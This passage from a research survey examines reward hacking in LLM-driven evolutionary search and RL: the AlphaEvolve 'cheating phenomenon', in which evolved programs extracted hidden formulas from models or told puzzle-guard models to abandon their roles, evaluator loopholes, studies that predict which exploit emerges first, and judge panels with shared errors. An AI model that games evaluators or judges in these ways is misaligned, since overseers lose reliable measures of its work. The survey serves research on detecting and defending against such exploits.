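|---|---|---|
| Separate roles | Optimizers that look up answers or approve their own patches | Exploits that need only text |
| Edit and example limits | Large rewrites, and memorizing many test cases at once | A single harmful instruction |
| Format check | Broken prompts and changed output formats | Any well-formed prompt |
| Frozen test cases | Rules that work only on the training cases | Errors in a judge or labels that both sets share |
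| Canary cases | Leaked answers, whatever the route | Leaks that don't include the canary's answer |

The vocabulary exploit could pass all of these checks. A single edit can add the preamble, which requires no files or examples and leaves the output format intact. Wahi expects the frozen cases to reveal blatant exploits of this kind. But the same judge scores those cases, as with GEPA's selection set, so the preamble would probably work there too. The only remaining check is the teacher, which is also a language model and would be reading text written to win its approval. A more reliable test needs a measure independent of the exploited judge, such as the precision score that stayed flat, or a second judge kept out of the search.

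An agent could also pass a canary without any leak if the optimizer is given the canary among the failed training cases and writes a rule that passes it. The alarm would still be useful, because it would reveal a prompt fitted to a nonsensical answer.

### What the checks stopped

Over roughly fifty iterations, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversions.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
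| The patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch contained too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed a canary case | 1 |

The six patches in the first row had passed the fixed rules, and the teacher had approved them. One of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests was therefore the most productive check. Its decision rule is fixed, but in most suites the pass rate depends at least partly on a judge, so it catches patches that the judge scores lower and keeps patches that the judge overrates.

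Some of the other rejections are weaker evidence for the checks. Two were for too many examples, but the optimizer had followed its instructions, which allowed three examples when the check allowed one. The placeholder incident is the gutted prompt described above, and Wahi writes elsewhere in the same paper that only a human audit caught it. None of the 13 entries is an exploit of the judge's preferences. The checks rejected nothing on the largest suite, which had 100 cases.

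Wahi still has no fixed check for a judge that demands particular wording, the weakness behind the vocabulary exploit, or for a judge that confuses serious faults with trivial ones. One judge failed an agent for reporting an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal instead of a stray semicolon in the same clause. Lenient judging has only a partial remedy, and Wahi hasn't measured its effect. One lenient judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained passwords and silently discarded its errors, and praised the error handling as defensive. Wahi also tried rewriting that judge's rubric, with little success.

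The teacher has similar weaknesses. After it rejects a patch, the optimizer tries again with the teacher's objections still in its conversation, so a patch that passes on the third attempt may be better or may only be better suited to this teacher. The rule against file access depends on a list of known phrasings, so an instruction worded differently can get through.

All of this comes from one author's account of private systems, and every agent and judge belonged to the same model family. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from one run. Of the 54 reference ratings for code quality, 39 came from a model tuned on human scores. Wahi didn't compare the loops with and without the checks, so it is unclear how much harm the rejected patches would have done or how many good patches the rules blocked.

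Wahi's best evidence that the improvements generalize comes from the 100-case suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 frozen ones. The gain on the frozen set amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. The field report shows that these failures can happen in ordinary use, but it provides little evidence of how often they happen or how well the checks work.

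### Cheating in AlphaEvolve's mathematical work

AlphaEvolve scores candidates with evaluators written in code, but its search still finds loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon" and give two main sources. The first is evaluators that check a condition only at sample points when it should hold everywhere. For instance, a function that must be positive can dip below zero between the points. The second is unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the evaluation.

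The researchers met the second problem in a guessing game, where AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program gained 1,000 units for each correct guess, lost 1 unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point, and lost 10 each time it asked a simple question of a language model that had been given the function. Testing each program on about a hundred functions required hundreds of calls to the model, so the researchers used a very cheap one. They instructed it never to reveal the function, but some ways of phrasing a question made it repeat the formula in its answer. The best programs used such questions to get the formula as quickly as possible.

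Georgiev and colleagues then restricted the model to "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, because a one-word answer can't contain a formula. The model still gave many wrong answers about complicated functions, so the evolved programs were less reliable than the team had hoped. They still beat programs that couldn't consult a model.

A similar problem arose with a logic puzzle. Three guards stand before doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies and one follows a mixed rule. A program may ask two yes-or-no questions before it picks a door. Cheap language models played the guards in all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that logically guarantee the $110, but these questions earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood them. Clearer wording raised the average to $94.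 Later programs earned the full $110 by telling the guards to abandon their roles and answer truthfully.

The strategy was already perfect at $83, so the remaining $27 came entirely from handling the models. The clearer wording made the models play their roles more accurately, while overriding the roles broke the rules of the puzzle. The fitness function counted only money, so it couldn't distinguish between the two. Although these models answered questions rather than grading candidates as judges do, a search can exploit their errors in the same way.

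In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Brown, He and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve, to look for bijections, rules that pair every member of one set with exactly one member of another. Each program's final score was a weighted average of a code-based measure and a judge's assessment. The code measured how close the program came to a perfect pairing. The judge looked for cheating, compared the program with its description and rated its simplicity.

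Some programs listed both sets and paired their items in order, which gives a perfect pairing but no mathematical insight. Explicit instructions and the judge's check stopped this. In a later search, a program got a near-perfect score by looking through the possible partners until it found one with the right property, though a mathematician would have rejected the program at once.

The same judge model also gave scores across the entire possible range when asked repeatedly about the same program, which made it hard to choose a weight for its scores. With a low weight, the judge's objections hardly affected a cheating program's score, and with a high weight, random high marks misdirected the search. Brown and colleagues recommend using a judge to filter out cheating programs and leaving the scoring to code. A filter limits the damage from random high marks because passing gives a program no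 advantage over others that pass. But a judge this inconsistent would sometimes let a cheating program through.

Reviewing the evaluator before a search catches some loopholes but not all. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. A language model checked each setup for known loopholes before the search began. It found many common ones, but exploits still appeared often during the searches. One candidate defined its own list type and redefined its "length". The mathematicians typically started with a short run, inspected the results, corrected the evaluator and started again.

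### Published guidance and two tests of simple checks

Google gives AlphaEvolve's users advice on such problems. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* starts with penalties. If

fitness = score − w × penalty,

then breaking a constraint pays whenever it raises the score by more than w times the penalty. With w = 2, a violation with a penalty of 1 is worthwhile if it adds 3 points to the score. The guidance recommends a much larger w and, if that fails, an explicit statement in the task description that such solutions are invalid.

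It also recommends fixed random seeds. A seed determines a program's random choices, so a fixed seed gives every candidate the same test data, and none can win through an easy draw. However, candidates can then adapt to those particular data. The guidance therefore also tells users to validate the winners on held-out data after the search. Its other checks look for signs of specific tricks:

- Search the candidate's code for forbidden functions, such as those that inspect the running program.
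- Confirm that the code outside the editable section is unchanged.
- Run the candidate twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Be suspicious of a candidate that finishes in microseconds, since it may simply contain the answer.
- Keep the scoring code in a file that the language model cannot see.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests a score of −10,000 or lower for programs that fail basic validation. For functional tests, it recommends partial credit, so a program that passes four of five tests gets 0.8. This helps the search identify programs that are nearly right, but it can also keep programs that never fully work, as may have happened with MADE's unfinished projects. The page also advises users to calculate scores in code instead of asking a language model. That isn't possible for essays, so searches that evolve them can apply the guidance only to the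 code around the judge.

A single missing check can let a search exploit its evaluator. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. Some evolved programs scored well by keeping everything, because the evaluator never compared the amount kept with the memory limit. The researchers fixed this with one line that checks the length of the output. They also discarded a program from a later stage of the search because it exploited the same kind of gap.

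StoreBench's developers audited 756 trials, closed the loopholes they found, and built an agent that tries every known exploit whenever they recalibrate the benchmark. This agent now scores 0.04 on average, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for agents that trade honestly.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) provides the controlled comparison that Wahi's report lacks, though it had only two runs per condition and no judge contributed to the score. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and maximize the sum of their radii. In half the conditions, a second agent read each candidate's code and excluded candidates that exploited the evaluator. When the stronger of two models wrote the candidates, this agent rejected 8% to 17% of them. Without the agent, the search reported sums above ten billion.

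Such scores are geometrically impossible. The circles' total area cannot exceed the square's, so the sum of their squared radii is at most 1/π, and the sum of their radii is at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. When the researchers discarded every score above 3 after the search, the best remaining result was 2.63599, identical to the best result with the second agent. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the agent improved the stronger model's search. With the weaker model, the agent found no exploits, and the searches that used it did slightly worse because its reviews used up part of the budget.

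## Which exploits a search finds first

In the circle-packing experiment, both models wrote candidates for the same flawed evaluator, but the reviewing agent found exploits only in the stronger model's code. An exploit can spread only if the mutation operator produces it and the judge accepts it, and the controlled tests of judges measured only whether judges accept exploits.

### Exposure

An exploit's exposure is the rate at which a generator produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. Suppose a search starts with 200 candidate essays, and three exploits occur at the following made-up rates.

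| Exploit | Produced | Accepted | Exposure | Accepted copies expected in 200 essays | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake expert quotation | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 0.18 | 16% |
| Unsupported claim of completeness | 2% | 30% | 0.60% | 1.20 | 70% |
| Repeated headings | 10% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.40 | 33% |

The unsupported claim will probably be the first exploit to succeed because it has the highest exposure, even though the judge accepts the fake quotation most often and the mutation operator produces repeated headings most often.

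When a judge gives graded scores, it accepts an exploit by scoring the candidate high enough to become a parent. The score required rises as the population improves, so the chance that the search finds and keeps a given exploit can change during a run even if the judge and the mutation operator stay the same.

### Predicting the first exploit

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this idea with reinforcement learning rather than evolutionary search. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A judge compared each response with the correct answer, and its verdict was the only reward.

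The exploits were 14 types of response that contain no real mathematics, such as bare punctuation, the opening words of a solution, a claim that the answer is correct, or text posing as a system message. The seven judges differed greatly in which types they accepted. One judge, a 35-billion-parameter model released in 2026, accepted a single punctuation mark as the correct answer to 84.7% of the problems but accepted almost none of the other types.

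The untrained model produced these responses only 19 times in 174,760, too rarely for an exploit to take hold in a short run. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with exploits. They made three versions of the model, so that each type of exploit made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. Before training, they measured how often each version produced each type and how often each judge accepted it.

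An exploit counted as established if its share of test outputs had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table shows how well four measures predicted the outcome. The last column gives the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen exploited type above a randomly chosen unexploited one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

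| Measure | First exploit predicted correctly | Exploited ranked above unexploited |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Production rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's general accuracy | not applicable | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest production rate. Acceptance rate alone identified the dangerous types nearly as well as exposure did, but it was much worse at predicting which would come first. A judge's general accuracy was a misleading guide to whether it would be exploited. On hard problems, the search exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs, and the other in only one.

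The 12 successes are not fully independent, because the runs started from only three versions of the model. Lyu and colleagues added six runs, each with its own starting version and only two types of exploit, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted a different winner from acceptance alone or production alone, and exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six runs.

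Four more runs used a fixed rule to reject one exploit, as a developer might after discovering it. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four. In the two runs where the rule blocked the exploit that had originally won, another took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

Exposure also predicted the timing. If x is the number of accepted exploits expected in each training step of 256 responses, the fitted formula is roughly

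step at which the exploit takes hold = 281 / x^1.03.

The formula predicts that an exploit with x = 2 will take hold around step 138, and one with x = 4 around step 68. In the six runs with two exploits, this happened 27% to 38% earlier than predicted.

### Hard problems and later takeovers

Exploits took hold in 12 of the 21 runs with added exploits and hard problems, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. The judges accepted the exploits equally often on both, about 14.7% of the time. The difference probably comes from the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

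GRPO draws several responses to each problem, here eight, and scales each reward by comparing it with the rest of the group. If q is the share of the group that the judge accepts, each accepted response gets a learning signal of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

An accepted response gets a training signal of 2.47 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. On a hard problem, an exploit is often one of the few accepted responses, so it has a large effect on the model. Early in training, the signal from an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as strong on hard problems as on easy ones.

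In six runs, including some of the extra ones, a second exploit later replaced the first, and in each case the judge accepted the second more often. At the start, an exploit competes mainly with honest attempts, many of them wrong. Once one exploit makes up most of the group, another can spread only if the judge accepts it more often and the model still produces it. In one run, the better-accepted exploit had already disappeared from the outputs, and the first was not replaced.

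### What should carry over to evolutionary search

No published experiment appears to have tested whether exposure predicts which exploit an evolutionary search finds first. The basic condition should still hold, because selection can't copy a candidate that never appears or that the judge rejects.

An exploit may take over sooner in an evolutionary search than in GRPO training. GRPO changes a model's weights slightly after each batch of responses, and the winning exploits in the main runs were rewarded between 234 and 804 times before they took hold. In an evolutionary search, one accepted copy of an exploit can become a parent immediately.

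If the judge scores every copy anew and the accepted ones reproduce equally, each generation multiplies an exploit's share of the population by its acceptance rate divided by the population's average acceptance rate. In the invented example, the fake quotation starts with a twentieth as many copies as the unsupported claim, but the judge accepts it three times as often. In a very large population, it would overtake the claim after three generations, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which is more than 20. In a population of 200, there is an 18% chance that the first generation contains a fake quotation. Exposure should therefore predict which exploit enters an evolutionary search first, while acceptance may soon determine which one dominates.

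Hard tasks could also favour exploits in evolutionary search, though not through reward scaling as in GRPO. Suppose a search keeps the top 20 of 100 candidates and breaks ties at random. If the task is hard and only ten get a high score, every exploit among them survives. If it is easy and 80 tie for the top score, each exploit among them has a one in four chance of surviving.

Production rates are also harder to measure in advance in evolutionary search. Lyu and colleagues could sample a starting model on fixed problems, but a mutation operator revises whatever parents it receives, so its rate of producing an exploit changes as the population does. Anyone using exposure as a warning would have to measure it again during the search.

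### Exploits that accompany good work

CHERRL, a test environment for reinforcement learning, adds known biases to a judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions or answer health questions. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second added a fixed bonus if the response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. This let the researchers track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

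The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, but at very different times. The table compares these times with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. The ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
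| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the model exploited features sooner if they were more closely associated with good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training for quality also spreads features that accompany quality. Selection should also spread them in evolutionary search, because it copies whole candidates. In the selection formula, this effect appears as a positive covariance between quality and the overvalued feature.

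Six runs are little evidence for this explanation. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is, so self-praise may have spread late partly because it was rare. The researchers tentatively use rarity to explain the lack of exploitation in the other two settings.

They also found that the share of outputs with an exploited feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after its discovery. The format, which was hard for the model, spread more slowly. When told to use it, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

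A format that is hard to produce may delay a search less when it evolves texts than when it evolves prompts. The mutation operator has to produce the format only once, and the search can then copy the text unchanged. With an evolved prompt, the executor has to produce the format again in every response.

### Evolution, sampling and reinforcement learning compared

Evolution can reach an exploit through intermediate versions that don't work. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) evolved short descriptions of features that a reward model might overvalue. Their target was Skywork-V2-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time.

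A language model proposes the first feature descriptions after seeing sample answers and their scores. Other models then rewrite answers with and without each feature. The search measures how much the feature changes the reward model's score and how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with it. It keeps the features that best combine a high reward with a low preference rate from the judge, and a language model writes variations of them.

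One line of descent led to a preference for three spaces between words.

| Generation | Feature | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

This line of features began with a typing error in one sampled answer. The reward model penalized the first two features, so a search that used only its score would probably have dropped them. They survived because the judge rated them so poorly. Of the 17 features that reached the final test, 10 had a significant effect in the expected direction on both the reward model and the judge, including an uncited quotation attributed to an official or agency.

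Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also found evidence that evolution discovered biases better than best-of-n. However, their search was designed to find flaws, whereas ordinary searches don't reward a candidate for displeasing a second judge and so may be less likely to evolve toward such biases.

Evolution had no overall advantage in a comparison on a different kind of loophole. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built simulations of rule systems such as airline ticketing and drug patents. Thirty-two of the simulations used real rules from before legislators or companies had closed known loopholes. A model wrote plans to get the best outcome under the rules, but was not told to look for loopholes.

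Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and EvoPrompt, an evolutionary method, each had the same number of attempts. The table shows recall, the percentage of known loopholes that the plans used. The "first plan" column counts only the first strategy that each method discovered. The last two columns show results for invented rules with planted loopholes, some set in realistic institutions and others in fictional worlds.

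| Method | Historical, first plan | Historical, all plans | Realistic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 33.75 | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| EvoPrompt | 43.44 | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37 | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

EvoPrompt did better than best-of-n on the first plan, but the two finished almost equal on the historical cases. Reinforcement learning did best on those cases and worst on the fictional rules. A language model also rated EvoPrompt's plans for the historical cases as less feasible than reinforcement learning's, at 1.91 out of 4 compared with 2.80.

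These loopholes are in the rules, so the results don't show how well each method exploits a judge's errors. The model's original training data may also have included descriptions of some of the historical loopholes.

Evolution can use more tokens than independent sampling even when both make the same number of attempts. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* reanalyzes logged runs in which an evolved program used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because the mutation prompt included earlier programs. With equal numbers of tokens and the exploits removed, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and by 23% to 28% in the other three, which were all on one geometry problem.

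Evolution's advantage over sampling also depended on the model. On the study's three system optimization tasks, it averaged about 2% with GPT-5 mini and 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When sampling does nearly as well, it has the added benefit of never generating new candidates from an exploit.

One of these tasks was the transaction benchmark that accepts incomplete schedules. Some evolved programs scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions and scored about five times the baseline. The searches that found this exploit found it early and with few resources, and selection then spread it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates received its score.

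Evolving a prompt may find fewer exploits than reinforcement learning does. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, reinforcement learning usually reached higher scores than GEPA but needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the executor. They suggest that GEPA explores less well because it makes a few large changes to a prompt, while reinforcement learning makes many small changes to the weights.

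### The mutation operator's habits and the population's diversity

With GPT-5 mini as the mutation operator, three of 120 runs ended with the transaction exploit as their best program. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 winning programs that the researchers checked used it. This difference could easily be chance. A real difference would have to come from how often each model wrote incomplete schedules, since the evaluator accepted the same ones in both cases.

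A mutation operator's reluctance also lowers exposure, as with Biddulph and Carroll's optimizers, which seldom proposed exploits in the judge-scored tasks until asked.

A model's habits also affect how the search proceeds after a discovery. Zhang and colleagues found that models with similar ability on a single attempt could search very differently. On a route-planning task, Gemini 1.5 Pro gradually settled on one group of similar solutions and kept improving them, while Mistral 7B continued to jump between distant ones. Novel candidates helped only when the population stayed fairly concentrated. A mutation operator that reliably refines good solutions would probably do the same with an exploit, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

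Using several models as mutation operators may widen the range of candidates. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. Four linked searches, each with a different model, found programs covering 80.6% of the behaviour categories tracked, compared with 63.0% for a single search with the same total number of model calls. The comparison changes the number of searches as well as the number of models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of mixing models.

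Mixing models can hurt performance. When Zhang and colleagues had a model that was worse at refining solutions write some of the offspring, results fell sharply on route planning and bin packing, and fell less consistently on prompt optimization.

Drawing candidates from several models can expose a search to more exploits, but it makes the exploits peculiar to each model less common. Suppose one of four models produces an exploit in 2% of its candidates and the others never do. An equal mixture of the four produces it in 0.5%. A search using the mixture would need about four times as many candidates to find the exploit as a search using only the first model, while a search using only the other three would never find it.

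Separate populations can also stop one strategy from taking over, as DebateQD's families did with deception, but they don't make the judge less likely to accept the exploit within each population.

Reducing diversity can lead a search to find fewer loopholes, but it also gives the search fewer chances to find genuine improvements. In Liu and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, making the model's output less random cut the average recall of loopholes from 0.70 to 0.57 on three sets of rules. This was the most effective training defence they tried.

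Rewarding diversity through a judge creates another score to exploit. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in which a Qwen model rewarded solutions for using different approaches. A GPT model that took no part in training judged the resulting solutions less diverse than those of a model trained only for correct answers. It also gave them lower diversity scores than the Qwen judge did, although it gave higher scores than the Qwen judge to solutions from models trained without the diversity reward.

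## Panels of several judges

An exploit that depends on one judge's preferences may fail with another judge. A judge panel is meant to guard against such exploits. Several judges score each candidate, and a program combines their verdicts into one score. How well this works depends on how the program combines the verdicts and how many mistakes the judges share.

### Ways to combine verdicts

Suppose three judges score two essays from 1 to 10. Essay A cites invented credentials, which raise only the first judge's score. Essay B is sound but plain.

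| Essay | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6.67 | 5 | 5 | 3.89 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 |

A has the higher mean, because one very high score outweighs two mediocre ones. B wins under the other three rules. It also wins a majority vote, because two of the three judges prefer it and the strength of the first judge's preference doesn't count.

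The rules give a different split when the outlying score is low. An essay with scores of 9, 9 and 4 beats B on the mean, the median and a majority vote, but loses on the minimum and on the mean with a penalty for disagreement. Those two rules help if the low score reflects a real flaw that the other judges missed, but hurt if the low score is wrong.

Taking the minimum also requires judges to use a common scale. If one judge marks everything two points lower than the others, it will nearly always set the minimum, and the other judges will rarely affect the result. When judges agree closely, the choice of rule hardly matters. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), which used three models to score diagnoses, found no clear advantage for the median over the mean because the models' scores were so close.

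For yes-or-no verdicts, taking the minimum means that every judge must approve. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies this rule for database queries. The table applies it to the three invented exploits from the discussion of exposure, assuming that each of five judges accepts an exploit at the original rate, independently of the others.

| Exploit | Exposure with one judge | With a majority of five | With all five |
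|---|---|---|---|
| Fake expert quotation | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| Unsupported claim of completeness | 0.60% | 0.33% | 0.005% |
| Repeated headings | 0.20% | under 0.001% | almost zero |

A majority vote nearly eliminates the repeated headings, which each judge accepts 2% of the time, but makes the fake quotation, which each judge accepts 90% of the time, slightly more likely to succeed. If all five judges must approve, the quotation has the highest exposure of the three exploits. A panel mostly stops exploits that fool few judges, so those that get through tend to fool nearly all of them. Real judges don't err independently, so the true figures are closer to those in the first column.

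### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the average of k errors is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

variance of the averaged error = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k).

With five judges and a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5, averaging the scores leaves 60% of the single-judge variance, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 50%. A panel of k judges is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges, so these five are equivalent to about 1.67.

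A bias that all the judges share doesn't shrink at all. The table shows how this affects a search, using the linear model of selection under its late conditions, when candidates differ little in quality (Q) but still differ in the overvalued feature (B). Each judge's random noise is independent of the others'.

| Scoring | Rise in Q per generation | Rise in B per generation |
|---|---|---|
| One biased judge | 0.03 | 0.35 |
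| Five judges, one of them biased | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Five judges, all with the same bias | 0.05 | 0.57 |

When only one of the five judges has the bias, the panel doubles the gain in quality and halves the spread of the exploit. When all five have it, the exploit spreads faster than with one judge, as it would if one biased judge had scored every candidate five times.

### Early experiments with reward models

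Early tests of this idea used reward models in best-of-n and reinforcement learning, not judges in evolutionary search. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters to stand in for true quality. They trained five small proxy reward models on its labels, with the same data but different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

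"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested three rules for combining the scores of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles improved final true quality over a single reward model by as much as 30% with clean training labels and by about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, true quality eventually declined under the mean but not under the other two rules. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance-adjusted mean reduced the decline, but stopping it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original model. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a penalty 20 times as large.

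Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion, using real human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretrained model with ensembles whose members each came from a different one.

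A best-of-n test on summaries of forum posts used a larger reward model to compare the selected summaries with ordinary ones. The larger model scored the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had selected it, 87.3% when five models with shared pretraining had, and 90% when five with separate pretraining had. Taking the mean of the models' scores was usually among the best ways to combine them, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

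Reinforcement learning still found exploits that worked on every member. The share of chatbot answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data, and the forum summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolated in the same wrong way once outputs moved far from the training data. The members would then agree on the wrong scores, so disagreement would not reveal the errors and penalizing it would not prevent them.

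### Small judges against a large one

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for panels of ordinary judges in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They combined three inexpensive models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared the panel with GPT-4. The panel agreed with human graders more than GPT-4 did on three sets of factual questions, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, against 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel was also less biased towards its members' own answers, and cost seven to eight times less to run.

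Part of the first gap came from GPT-4's prompt, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73. On the third set, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. These evaluations were all static, meaning nobody was optimizing answers against the panel.

### How many mistakes judges share

In recent measurements, most panels were equivalent to two to four independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 model-prompt combinations to check labels for online shopping.

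| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Li, Yu and Li (2026) counted errors against a single correct label in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* and found that 32 models gave only about two effective votes.

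Choosing judges from different companies has a limited benefit. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli's figures were much closer, at about 0.44 and 0.39, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. Correlation also seems to depend on ability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues saw the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one.

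Mixing strong and weak judges adds independence but does not always improve accuracy. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, which raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one test, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a harder safety test, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

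Li and colleagues found a more selective method, which starts with the five or seven most accurate judges and swaps out at most two. The judges they removed ranked among the top six, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and their measured diversity by 25% to 56%, because the strongest judges had largely duplicated one another.

A panel can also do worse than its best member. Kohli's panel tied with the best judge on one dataset and scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on two others, while the *SynthAVE* panel beat all its members. Using the best judge alone requires reliable labels to identify it. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors to 0.46.

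Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied how a mistake shared by several judges affects reinforcement learning. They trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Strict judges often rejected correct answers about former states, such as Belgrade for the capital of Yugoslavia. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Training on a majority vote of five judges made the two models say "I don't know" for 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. In an evolutionary search, this kind of mistake would eliminate good candidates instead of promoting bad ones.

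### A fixed panel under a long search

If the judges and the rule for combining their scores stay the same, a panel works as a single fitness function. The search only has to raise the combined score, which doesn't require fooling each judge separately.

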